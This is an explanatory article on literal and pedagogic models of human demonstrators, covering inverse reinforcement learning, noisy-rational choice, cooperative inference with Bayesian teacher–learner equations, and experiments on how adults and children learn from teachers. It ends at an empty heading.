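# Literal and pedagogic models of human demonstrators and teachers

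## Acting, teaching and what a learner assumes

Literal and pedagogic models are two accounts of how a person chooses what to do while someone else learns from her. In a literal model, she just does the task. In a pedagogic model, she also chooses her actions for what they will teach. Psychologists use these models to study how children and adults learn from other people, and computer scientists use them to build machines that work out what people want from what they do. A human or machine learner needs some assumption about the person, because the same action can support different conclusions depending on why she took it.

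In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compare how a cook prepares chicken alone and in front of a complete novice. Alone, she cooks it as efficiently as she can while keeping it away from other food. With the novice watching, she may wash her hands thoroughly and in full view to teach him that raw chicken should not touch anything else. He would learn this rule if he took the long wash as a lesson, but would learn little if he took it as habit.

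### Demonstrator, learner and reward function

The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour a learner watches. She knows something the learner does not, and most of the models express this knowledge as a reward function, a rule that scores how good each state or action is. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour aims for a high score. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a program starts with the reward function and uses trial and error to find behaviour that scores well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), traces IRL to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

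Inferring a reward function can help a learner act well in situations that the demonstration did not cover. A novice who only copies the cook can deal with this chicken in this kitchen, but one who understands what she cares about will also wipe down a chopping board that she never used. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. A literal reading suits these travellers because they were trying to get somewhere and presumably did not choose their routes to teach Google.

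Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because many functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who keeps to the pavement may be obeying a rule against walking on the lawn, or she may not care whether she walks on it.

### Noisy choice and Bayes' rule

To weigh one candidate reward function against another, the learner has to know how a person with each of them would act. Assuming perfect choice is too strict, since a single slip would then rule out the truth. The usual assumption is noisily rational (or Boltzmann) behaviour, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

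P(action) ∝ exp(value / temperature)

The value of an action includes its immediate reward and the reward the person can expect later if she goes on acting well. Dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. A higher temperature represents a more careless person. If she chooses between two actions that differ in value by 1, she picks the better one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Near zero she almost always picks the best action, and at very high temperatures she picks almost at random. Two actions of equal value are equally likely at any temperature. Many papers use the inverse of the temperature, write it β and call it the rationality parameter.

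*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and traces the argument behind it to psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work. It is also the standard assumption when AI systems learn from people's preferences between two outputs, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification, which starts from a person who does well enough on average but doesn't always choose the best option. Among the probability distributions that meet this condition, the exponential one has the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest further assumptions.

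The formula implies that the relative odds of two actions do not depend on which other actions are available. Pitis points out that this fails when some of the options are near-duplicates. If a second path across a lawn opens next to the first, the formula predicts more walking on the lawn, although nobody's preferences have changed.

A literal learner runs the formula backwards, using Bayes' rule:

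P(reward function | behaviour) = P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function) / P(behaviour)

On the right, P(reward function) is the prior, which is what the learner believes before it sees any behaviour. P(behaviour | reward function) is the likelihood, which the learner calculates with the noisily rational formula. For a sequence of actions, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. P(behaviour) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidate reward functions, and dividing by it makes the learner's updated beliefs sum to one.

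### Pavement and grass

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a small example to explain the possible pairings of person and learner. A robot knows it may walk on the pavement but has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. It watches which way a person walks to her destination.

A literal human acts to achieve her goal, without regard to what a watcher learns. If walking on the grass is allowed, both routes suit her equally well and she takes each half the time. If it isn't allowed, she keeps to the pavement. A literal learner assumes that the human it is watching is literal.

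A pedagogic human chooses her behaviour at least partly for what it will teach a literal learner. When the grass is open, she always crosses it, because this shows the learner that it is open, whereas walking along the pavement would leave the learner unsure. When the grass is off limits, she keeps to the pavement, as a literal human would. A pedagogic learner interprets what it sees as the behaviour of a pedagogic human. Some papers call this learner "pragmatic".

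Now suppose the learner starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. Out of 100 situations, the grass is open in 50 and off limits in 50. A literal human takes the pavement in 25 of the first group and all 50 of the second, so the grass is open in 25 of the 75 cases where the person takes the pavement. The literal learner gives "grass allowed" a probability of 1/3. A pedagogic human never takes the pavement when the grass is open, so the pedagogic learner gives "grass allowed" a probability of 0.

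| | Literal | Pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Human takes the pavement if the grass is open | 1/2 | 0 |
| Human takes the pavement if the grass is off limits | 1 | 1 |
| Learner's belief in "grass allowed" after seeing pavement | 1/3 | 0 |
| Learner's belief in "grass allowed" after seeing grass | 1 | 1 |

Both learners watched the same walk, but the pedagogic learner infers more from it because it also considers the route the person didn't take. She could have crossed the grass, which would have been the clearest way to show that it was allowed. The pedagogic learner assumes she wanted to be clear, so it concludes that the grass is off limits. The literal learner can't make this inference because it assumes the person has no reason to prefer a more informative route.

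Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that even as the demonstrator approaches perfect rationality, a literal learner remains uncertain after one observation if the action it saw is also optimal under another hypothesis it still considers possible. The learner's belief approaches a limit that depends on how many actions are optimal under each hypothesis. Here one action is optimal if the grass is off limits and two are if it is open, so the belief in "grass allowed" approaches 1/3. With two separate paths across the grass, three actions would be optimal if it is open, and the limit would drop to 1/4, so the near-duplicate problem also affects the learner's conclusions.

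Repetition helps the literal learner. If the person makes a new choice each day and takes the pavement every time, the literal learner's belief falls to 1/5 after the second walk and 1/9 after the third. It approaches the pedagogic learner's answer, but more slowly.

### What the stronger inference stakes on the person

The pedagogic learner gives "grass allowed" a probability of 0 only because it assumes that the person would always cross the grass if it were open. Suppose she was literal after all and the grass was open. She would still take the pavement half the time, and each time the pedagogic learner would wrongly become certain that the grass was forbidden. Prior knowledge would not prevent this error. A literal learner who began 80% sure that the grass was open would still give that a probability of 2/3 after seeing her on the pavement, but the pedagogic learner would drop to 0 from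 any starting probability below 1. If she then crossed the grass the next day, the pedagogic learner could not use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, because it would already have ruled out "grass allowed", and her walk would be impossible under "grass forbidden".

The opposite mistake is milder in this example. A pedagogic human takes the pavement only because the grass is off limits, but a literal learner who watches her still assigns "grass allowed" a probability of 1/3. The learner leans toward the right answer, but Milli and Dragan describe its inference as too weak, and the pedagogic learner's inference from a literal human as too strong. Both are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of the human and how the human behaves. Milli and Dragan also work out how much each mismatch hurts the pair's performance.

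Formal models usually don't assume that the teacher always picks the best examples. In pedagogical sampling, the teacher chooses examples with probability proportional to how strongly they lead a learner to the right hypothesis. Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching the concept of even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit the concept, but a naive learner who saw the first would probably conclude that "even" means "the number 2", so a helpful teacher prefers the second.

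On the lawn, crossing the grass brings a literal learner's belief in "grass allowed" to 1 and taking the pavement brings it to 1/3. When the grass is open, then, a teacher who samples in proportion crosses it three times in four. A pedagogic learner who expects this kind of teacher gives "grass allowed" 1/5 after seeing the pavement. Ho and colleagues add an exponent to the rule for more determined teachers. Squaring the beliefs before comparing them raises the teacher's rate of crossing to nine in ten and lowers the learner's belief to 1/11, and larger exponents push it towards 0. How far a pedagogic learner goes beyond a literal one therefore depends on how devoted a teacher it takes the person to be. (A teacher could also allow for a learner who expects teaching, and so on without end.)

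Real demonstrators tend to have two aims at once. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes. He wants the shoes tied (an instrumental goal, in the paper's terms) and he wants her to learn how to tie them (a belief-directed goal). People in his position tie slowly, exaggerate the movements and pause at the important steps, which would be wasted effort if they only wanted the shoes tied.

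### Grice and the reasons for saying something

These models draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that an audience reasons about why someone chose a particular signal. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation normally follow a cooperative principle, in which each makes the contribution that the conversation's shared purpose calls for at that point. Hearers rely on this, so they can infer more than the words mean. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know that the reader wants more than this and could easily supply it, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

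The reference works like the walk along the pavement, since in both cases the audience learns from what a cooperative person left out. Grice himself treated talk as a kind of purposive behaviour and compared it to practical help. If I need four screws while we mend a car, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, likewise hold that the analysis applies in principle to communication without words. A hearer can start from the conventional meaning of words, whereas someone watching an action has only its ordinary purpose to start from, which is why the pedagogic models are built on a literal one.

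Later researchers expressed this reasoning in terms of probability. Goodman and Stuhlmuller (2013) describe one such framework, the rational speech-act theory, in which a listener uses Bayesian inference about a speaker who means to inform. Grice's account also depends on two conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), the parties in the cases he had in mind are communicating to achieve a shared goal, and they know that they are. Without these conditions the inference doesn't hold, so a clerk who records the same pupil's attendance in a register implies nothing about the pupil's ability in philosophy.

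### When the learner does not know

Sometimes a demonstrator makes her purpose clear. In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank imagine a newcomer looking for the best coffee in Paris. A tourist buys a cup at one café, probably chosen at random. Véronique, who lives in the newcomer's neighbourhood, buys one at a second café, perhaps because she knows it is good or perhaps because she is in a hurry. Madeleine, another neighbour, buys hers at a third, catches the newcomer's eye and nods at the cup. The third café is the newcomer's best choice because Madeleine's nod is an ostensive cue, a signal (such as eye contact or "look!") that an action is meant to communicate.

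Without a signal such as a nod, the learner has to guess whether the adult is teaching, and the guess affects what the learner does next. Children often overimitate, copying actions that visibly contribute nothing to the result. This is more sensible if the adult was teaching than if the adult was just getting something done, because a knowledgeable teacher would not include a step without a reason.

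A machine that helps people must also guess whether a person is teaching it or just acting. Some researchers describe this situation as an assistance game (also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL), in which human and machine cooperate to maximise a shared reward function that only the human knows. The human does better when the machine understands her, so she has a reason to signal what she wants, and a machine that expects signals seems well suited to her. But she may be thinking only about the job in front of her, or may not realise that the machine is learning. Milli and Dragan add that people may differ in this. A designer who must choose the machine's assumption in advance therefore has the same problem as a child who has seen no nod, because neither knows which kind of person the learner is watching.

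## The rectangle game: choosing examples to teach

In a teaching game, one participant picks examples to teach a concept. The experimenter tells the learner that a teacher picked them, so the learner has no doubt about their purpose. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman introduced the method in 2008, together with a Bayesian model of what both participants should do. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) developed the model and tested it on three kinds of concept. In the rectangle game, the teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it. The learner sees only the marked points and has to work out the rectangle.

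### Two linked equations

The teacher knows the correct hypothesis h and has to choose data d, such as a pair of marked points. The learner sees d and has to infer h. The model has one equation for each of them:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The first equation is pedagogical sampling, and the second is Bayes' rule with the teacher's way of choosing as the likelihood. (Here d is a set of examples, but it could also be a whole sequence of actions, as in later experiments with coloured tiles.)

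The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At α = 0 she picks at random among all the examples that fit the hypothesis, so she isn't helping. At α = 1 the probability that she picks an example is proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the hypothesis, so she shows an example that leaves him 80% sure twice as often as one that leaves him 40% sure. As α goes to infinity, she uses only the most convincing example. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 in all their results. They consider it safer to spread the choice over several good examples, because a teacher who insists on the single best one needs to know exactly what the learner believes beforehand.

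Neither equation can be solved alone, because each contains the quantity that the other defines. One way to solve them together is fixed-point iteration, which starts with a guess about how the teacher picks examples and uses the second equation to work out what a learner would believe. It then puts those beliefs into the first equation to get a more helpful teacher, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

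Suppose that hypothesis 1 allows only example a, and hypothesis 2 allows a or b. This is the same as the lawn example, with the pavement as a and the grass as b. The learner initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, α is 1, and the starting guess is a teacher who picks at random from the examples the true hypothesis allows. In the first round, the learner who sees a believes hypothesis 1 with probability 2/3, just as the literal learner does.

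In the second round the teacher samples in proportion to these beliefs, and a learner who expects this reaches 4/5, as on the lawn. In the third round the teacher uses the new beliefs. Under hypothesis 2, the learner's belief in the truth would be 1/5 after seeing a and 1 after seeing b, so she shows a with probability (1/5) / (1/5 + 1) = 1/6. A learner who expects this and sees a gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/6) = 6/7, which rises to 8/9 in the next round. After k rounds the belief is 2k / (2k + 1), which approaches certainty slowly and takes 50 rounds to pass 99%.

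The belief rises faster when α is larger, reaching 122/123 in the third round at α = 2. At α = 0, it stays at 2/3 in every round.

The starting guess matters because the equations can have several solutions. If both hypotheses allowed both examples, teacher and learner could satisfy the equations by using a for hypothesis 1 and b for hypothesis 2, or the other way round. The equations would also hold if the teacher used both examples indiscriminately, but then the learner would learn nothing. Shafto and colleagues start from ordinary random sampling and use the solution that iteration reaches. They don't claim that people carry out these iterations mentally, since the equations only describe where the reasoning should end up.

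### Random draws and blind picks

"Ordinary random sampling" can mean two things. In strong sampling, someone draws at random from the things that fit the concept, such as by pointing to one of the cats in a room and saying "cat". In weak sampling, she picks any object without regard to the concept and then says whether it is a cat. Under strong sampling, each member of a smaller concept is more likely to be drawn, so the learner favours smaller concepts that fit the examples. Under weak sampling, the chance of picking an object doesn't depend on which concept is true, so the learner can only rule out concepts that contradict the label.

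In the worked example, a learner who hears that a blindly picked a fits the concept should stay at 1/2, because a fits both hypotheses. If he then reasons about a teacher who can only show fitting examples, his belief rises from this lower starting point:

| Round | Belief in hypothesis 1 after a, starting from random draws | The same belief, starting from blind picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
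| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 6/7 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 7/8 |

Both sequences approach 1, but they would not if the teacher could also show examples that don't fit. She could then teach hypothesis 1 by showing b with the label "no". Showing a would be an equally poor choice under both hypotheses, so a learner who saw a would stay at 1/2 in every round.

Shafto and colleagues work through a one-dimensional version of the rectangle game in which the concept is an unbroken stretch of a line with three positions. The teacher labels two of the positions. Suppose the stretch covers all three. If she labels the left and middle positions "inside", or the middle and right, the stretch could still be shorter. Labelling the two ends "inside" rules out any shorter stretch. A teacher choosing at random would use each pair a third of the time, but after one round of the model she chooses the two ends half the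 time and each of the other pairs a quarter of the time.

### Rectangles

For the full game, the model divides the board into a 6 × 6 grid with 196 possible rectangles and 5,040 possible pairs of labelled points. It predicts that teachers will generally put two inside points in opposite corners and will put outside points just beyond the edge. A learner given random points could be certain of the rectangle only after seeing six particular points, two inside and four outside, but a learner with a helpful teacher can make a strong inference from two points.

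The participants were 73 undergraduates at the University of Louisville. Eighteen of them taught first, clicking on two points for each of 30 rectangles while the computer marked each point as inside or outside. After an adjustment for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners, compared with 50% expected from random clicking. Of their outside points, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle, compared with a third expected by chance.

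These 18 students and another 26 then saw labelled points, were told that a teacher had chosen them, and drew the rectangle they thought she had in mind. The experimenters had in fact generated the points. Given two inside points, both groups tended to put them in the rectangle's corners. They also drew the edge close to outside points. A further 29 students, who learned without a teacher, showed neither tendency. When one point was inside and the other outside, only the students who had taught first tended to put the inside point in a corner.

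The comparison with the 29 is confounded because they picked their own points and then found out whether these were inside, so they differed from the others in which points they saw as well as in what they believed about them. The rival model, in which points are drawn at random from the concept, also predicts fairly tight rectangles around two inside points, although looser ones than the pedagogical model does.

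A good example can be well away from the boundary. In a 1997 experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, people teaching categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart preferred such examples. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this pattern by assuming that the learner sees the shapes imprecisely and could mistake a borderline case for a member of the other category. The teacher's best choice therefore depends on both what the learner believes and what he can perceive.

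### Line lengths

The second experiment separated what learners saw from what they believed about it. The concept was a "widget", a box containing a line. The lines on 27 cards ranged from 8 to 22 mm and averaged 14.5 mm. Twenty-eight undergraduates at Berkeley each chose three cards to teach someone how the lengths varied. Random draws would most often produce three medium lines, whereas the pedagogical model favours one short, one medium and one long. Nearly half the teachers chose one of each, and the pedagogical model fitted the 28 choices far better than random drawing (χ² = 69.04, p < 0.001).

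Another 84 people each saw three cards and rated how likely nine new lines were to be widgets. Some saw cards a teacher had chosen, and others saw random cards. In each group, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had chosen the cards and told the rest that the cards were random.

People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines, whichever kind of cards they saw. A teacher would have included the extremes, so a learner who trusts her can take the shortest and longest lines he sees as roughly the limits of the concept. The rival model, which assumes random drawing, cannot explain this difference because it predicts the same ratings for both stories, since the cards are real widgets in each.

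The ratings were broadest among people who saw a teacher's cards but thought they were random, and narrowest among people who saw random cards but thought a teacher had chosen them. The model had predicted the order of all four groups. The group with the narrowest ratings was in the position of a pedagogic learner watching a literal human. Random cards tend to span a smaller range than a teacher's, and these learners treated that smaller range as deliberate.

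### Causes and effects

In the third experiment, each concept was a causal system of three variables. Switching on a variable usually switched on the variables it caused. In a common-effect system, two variables each cause the third. In a chain, the first causes the second and the second causes the third. In a common-cause system, one variable causes both of the others. In the model, a cause switches on its effect 90% of the time, and variables come on by themselves 5% of the time.

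Of the 86 Louisville students, 30 taught first, by choosing two variables to switch on. The model predicts that teachers will switch on each cause in turn for a common effect, and the first variable and then the second for a chain. For a common cause, the most likely choice under the model is to switch on the cause twice. The students' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for the common effect, 0.94 for the chain and 0.97 for the common cause, although each correlation covers only six possible pairs.

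The learning task gave people evidence that more than one system could explain. For example, if someone switches on the same variable twice and everything comes on both times, the system could equally well be a chain or a common cause. But a teacher with a chain in mind would have used her second turn to switch on the middle variable, to show that it drives the last one. A learner who trusts her should therefore prefer the common cause. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the examples did prefer it, whether or not they had taught first. A control group of 26, who were told that the person was trying to work out the system for herself, showed no preference.

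Other cases gave weaker results. In a second ambiguous scenario, the control group also leaned towards the common cause. The preferences of students who had taught first clearly differed from those of the controls, but the difference was borderline for students who had only heard about a teacher (p = 0.054). Two further scenarios included a surprise, such as a variable that switched everything on the first time but not the second. Only the students who had taught first drew the predicted conclusions in these scenarios.

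Across the rectangle and causal experiments, students who had taught first showed all seven learning effects the model predicts, while students who had only heard about a teacher showed four. In the rectangle experiment, the second group had looked at the same rectangles without choosing points, so familiarity with the rectangles doesn't explain the gap. Shafto and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a teacher's choices from scratch is demanding, and that someone who has just taught can remember which examples suited which concept. If so, people who know they are being taught may still draw weaker conclusions than the model predicts.

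### When the reasoning settles

The experiments rely on the iteration reaching a stable answer for the concepts they use. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) later studied mathematically when this happens in general. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* represents the problem as a table with a row for each example and a column for each hypothesis, where each cell records how well the two fit. With even priors and α = 1, a learner's step rescales each row to add up to 1, and a teacher's step does the same to each column. Mathematicians already knew this procedure as Sinkhorn iteration.

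Yang and colleagues measure success with a cooperative index, the average probability that the learner infers the hypothesis the teacher has in mind. When there are as many examples as hypotheses, the index reaches its maximum of 1 if there is exactly one way to pair each hypothesis with a different example that fits it. The worked example meets this condition because hypothesis 1 can only be paired with a, which leaves b for hypothesis 2. The index is 2/3 after one round starting from blind picks, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. If both examples fitted both hypotheses equally well, both pairings would be possible and the index would stay at 1/2.

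Their convergence result covers square tables that allow a complete pairing. In *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) proved that with even priors the iteration converges for every table, square or not, with no empty row or column. They also showed that small changes to the table produce small changes in the result. In one three-by-three case, raising a cell from 1 to 1.5 moved the final probabilities by at most 0.034. Putting 0.5 into an empty cell moved them by up to 0.155, so whether an example is possible at all matters more than exactly how well it fits.

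Suppose that hypothesis 1 in the worked example allows b, but only one-hundredth as readily as a. After seeing a, the learner's final belief in hypothesis 1 drops from 1 to 10/11. If the ratio is one in 10,000 instead, the belief is 100/101. The belief approaches 1 as the ratio approaches 0, but the loss of confidence is much larger than the ratio itself.

### Different starting beliefs

Real teachers and learners rarely start with the same beliefs. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) allow for any priors by treating teaching as optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. They prove that the teacher's and learner's final strategies change continuously with their priors and with the table they share, so two people who nearly agree at the start will end up with nearly matching strategies.

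In the worked example, the climb to certainty depends on the even priors. If teacher and learner both give hypothesis 1 a prior of 45%, the learner's belief in it after seeing a converges to 90%, and with a prior of 20% it converges to 40%. For any prior up to one half, the final belief is twice the prior. Suppose instead that the teacher assumes even odds, while the learner privately starts at 45% and thinks the teacher does too. In the limit, the teacher shows a only when hypothesis 1 is true, but the learner will be only 90% sure of it. With a private prior of 20%, the learner would be only 40% sure and would lean towards the wrong hypothesis after seeing the best example available. Continuity therefore limits the error much better when the learner's prior is 45% than when it is 20%.

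Wang and colleagues use an exponent much like α and show that large values, which represent a very determined teacher, amplify such mismatches between the two parties' tables. If the tables favour different pairings of examples with hypotheses, the two parties approach complete misunderstanding as the exponent grows without bound. This supports the decision in the 2014 experiments to keep α moderate.

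In their simulations, altering 3% of the cells in one party's table disrupted communication less under the full iteration than under a single round. According to their survey of earlier work, most models in robotics and machine teaching stop after a single round, which saves computation but makes communication less robust when the two parties disagree. The simulated tables were random, however, so the advantage may differ in size for concepts that people actually teach.

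All of this assumes that the teacher gives her examples at once. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020), she gives one at a time and recalculates after each, using the learner's updated beliefs as the next prior. The simulated learners reached the right hypothesis considerably faster than ordinary Bayesian learners. Their conclusions can also depend on the order of the examples, unlike those of ordinary Bayesian learners, because the meaning of each example depends on the ones before it. This method requires the teacher to know the learner's initial beliefs and track how they change.

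### Teaching patterns in text

People do pay attention to order when they are free to. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked online workers to teach regular expressions, which are patterns that programmers use to search text. Most workers had never used one, so the instructions gave the four rules in English: at least three lower-case a's and nothing else, exactly five digits, any string that ends in s, and any string enclosed in square brackets. The workers could write as many strings as they liked, labelling each as matching or not matching. Ouyang and Frank kept the data from 39 of the 40 workers.

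As in the rectangle game, teachers preferred negative examples that only just broke the rule. Many of these were lightly edited copies of positive examples, such as "1234" straight after "12345" for the five-digit rule. Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were within two edits of each other and found an average of 3.27 clusters per set, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Clusters usually began with a positive example (102 times, compared with 28 for a negative one), and teachers tended to finish one cluster before starting the next.

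The 2014 model doesn't predict this structure. It scores a set of examples by the hypotheses the set rules out, so it can account for near misses, but it can't account for the resemblance between neighbouring examples or for the positive one coming first. Teachers in the rectangle game didn't pair examples this way. They placed outside points near the rectangle's edge, but not near their inside points. Ouyang and Frank conclude that people may teach complex concepts differently from simple ones. A plausible reason is that two strings can differ in many ways, and changing only one character shows the learner which difference matters.

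They then tested whether a machine could benefit from taking into account that the examples came from teachers. Their literal learner treated the strings as if they had been picked without regard to the rule and then labeled. Their pedagogic learner calculated which set a helpful teacher would have given for each rule, assuming that she also prefers few and short examples. To keep the calculation manageable, they limited each learner to three rules, the true one and two similar ones, and to example sets that people had written.

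The pedagogic learner generally did better than the literal learner. In one setting, it gave the right answer a probability of 0.8, while the literal learner gave it 0.25. The two performed equally well at α = 1, but Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may have a higher α. Their exponent also applies to the teacher's preference for short examples, so its value isn't strictly comparable with the one in the 2014 experiments. The test is a proof of concept, with only three candidate rules at a time, but it shows that a learner can benefit from a model of teaching that leaves out the clusters and their order.

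The workers also mislabelled 6.6% of their strings. Ouyang and Frank conjecture that such mistakes are particularly damaging when the learner expects help, because he will look for a purpose in the mislabelled examples.

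## A toy with hidden functions: what children infer from omissions

In the teaching games, the experimenter told learners whether a teacher had picked the examples. Young children usually have to judge this from how an adult behaves. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested whether preschoolers can make this judgment and what the children infer about things an adult doesn't show them.

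The toy was made of coloured plastic pipes and had four functions that a child couldn't guess by looking at it. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. A button hidden in one end of a blue tube lit up the other end, a pad played musical notes, and two black tubes contained mirrors that showed the child's face in reverse.

### Four introductions to the toy

The first experiment took place in a science museum with 85 children aged four to six. The experimenter told 25 of them that she would show them how her toy worked. She pulled the yellow tube to make the squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and did it again. The other children formed three groups of 20. In the interrupted group she gave the same demonstration, but then said she had forgotten to write something down and had to do it right away. In the naive group she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as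 if by accident, and repeated the action in apparent surprise. In the baseline group she only looked at the toy with the child. She then invited every child to play and try to figure out how the toy worked.

| Introduction | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
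| Naive adult | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

The taught children explored least on every measure. Bonawitz and colleagues compared them with the average of the other groups, and all the differences were statistically significant. The result for playing time is the least convincing, since the naive group played only 13 seconds longer than the taught group. Shorter play doesn't explain why the taught children tried fewer things, because they had already tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute (3.16, compared with 3.75 to 4.90 in the other groups). Seeing the squeak doesn't explain it either, since the naive group also saw it and found about as many other functions as the baseline group.

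### What a missing demonstration implies

Bonawitz and colleagues explain the difference with the linked teacher and learner equations from the rectangle game. Suppose a child has seen the squeak and thinks there is a one in four chance that the blue tube also does something. A naive adult doesn't know which parts work, so she is equally likely to leave the blue tube alone whether or not it works. The two likelihoods in Bayes' rule are equal, so the child's belief stays at one in four.

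A helpful teacher who knows the toy chooses what to show according to what the child will then believe. If the blue tube works, showing it makes the child certain of the truth, while leaving it out gives the truth a probability of only 1/4. Under pedagogical sampling she therefore leaves it out with probability (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5. If the tube does nothing, she could demonstrate that too, but the child already gives the truth a probability of 3/4. She leaves it out with probability (3/4) / (3/4 + 1) = 3/7. A child who expects this kind of teacher and sees her stop after the squeak concludes:

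P(blue tube works | left out) = (1/4 × 1/5) / (1/4 × 1/5 + 3/4 × 3/7) = 7/52 ≈ 13%

Another round of the same reasoning lowers the figure to 8%. The inference depends on working parts being rare, as Bonawitz and colleagues assume. If the child started with even odds that the tube worked, the teacher would be equally likely to leave it out whether or not it worked, and the child would learn nothing from the omission.

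An interrupted teacher may have had more to show. If the child thinks there is an even chance that she had to stop before showing him the blue tube, his belief drops only to 22%. The interrupted children's share of time on the squeaker was indeed between those of the taught and naive groups, although they also found more of the other functions than any other group. The experimenter made eye contact with them and said "Watch this!", as she did with the taught children, so these cues alone don't produce the full effect.

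### Lessons meant for someone else

In the model, a teacher chooses examples to suit a particular learner's beliefs. A child who overhears a lesson can therefore learn from it as if it were meant for him, if he thinks the intended learner knows about as much as he does. The second experiment tested this with 64 preschoolers. The experimenter either taught the child directly or went to a table about two metres away. There she taught the child's parent, taught another child, or acted as a literal human, saying to herself that she liked to make her toy squeak and then making it squeak twice.

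| Whom the demonstration was for | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Another child | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| The child's parent | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| The adult herself | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children who were taught directly, or who overheard another child being taught, explored the toy less than children in the other two groups. Total playing time did not differ significantly. Preschoolers thus seem to interpret an action as a pedagogic learner would when it is part of a lesson for someone like them, but as a literal learner would when the adult does the same thing for her own enjoyment.

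Another explanation is that the children paid less attention to a lesson given to their own parent than to one given to an unfamiliar child. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that children learned to make the toy squeak equally well in both conditions.

### Sound reasoning about an incomplete teacher

The taught children wrongly inferred that the toy had no functions beyond those they were shown, but the inference was reasonable. A helpful teacher who knew all four functions and had time would have shown them all, leaving the children little to discover. The inference failed because the experimenters had deliberately built a toy with more functions than they would demonstrate.

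Instruction does harm when the teacher knows, or has time to show, only one function and the child takes her demonstration as complete. Even an expert can't demonstrate an undiscovered use. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore see no general answer to whether the benefits of instruction outweigh its drawbacks, but they suggest letting children investigate first when the teacher knows little. In MIT News' *Don’t show, don’t tell?*, Laura Schulz, one of the researchers, adds that nobody should have to learn reading or driving by exploration, but that teachers can tell children when there may be more to learn.

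The toy experiments do not show whether the children concluded that the toy did only one thing or that squeaking was the proper way to play with it, because either belief would keep them playing with the yellow tube. Experiments in which children judge the teacher help to distinguish the two beliefs.

### Sins of omission

Hyowon Gweon and colleagues ran such experiments in 2014, according to MIT News' *The whole truth*. They let six- and seven-year-olds explore a toy until the children had found everything it did. Some children had a toy with four buttons, which worked a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music, while others had a toy that looked nearly identical but had only the wind-up button. A puppet teacher then showed a puppet pupil only the wind-up mechanism.

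The children rated the teacher's helpfulness from 1 to 20. Those who knew about the other three functions gave much lower ratings, even though every teacher had given the same demonstration. They apparently expected the teacher to convey what the toy could do. If they had taken the demonstration only as a rule about how to play, the undemonstrated functions should have mattered less.

In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy that had four. Children who knew he had left out functions of the first toy explored the new one much more thoroughly than children who had seen a complete demonstration of the first. According to the model, they no longer assumed he would show them every function he knew, so his showing only one was weaker evidence that the toy had no others.

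A child new to a toy lacks this protection, since these children could spot the omission only because they had already explored the toy. Younger children also need more help. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) asked children to rate a complete and an incomplete teacher. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds told them apart in either order, but the 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the complete teacher first. These younger ages covered most of the age range in the 2011 experiments, so children who draw strong conclusions from a teacher's omissions may not notice on their own that a teacher is incomplete.

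### Ignorance as an excuse

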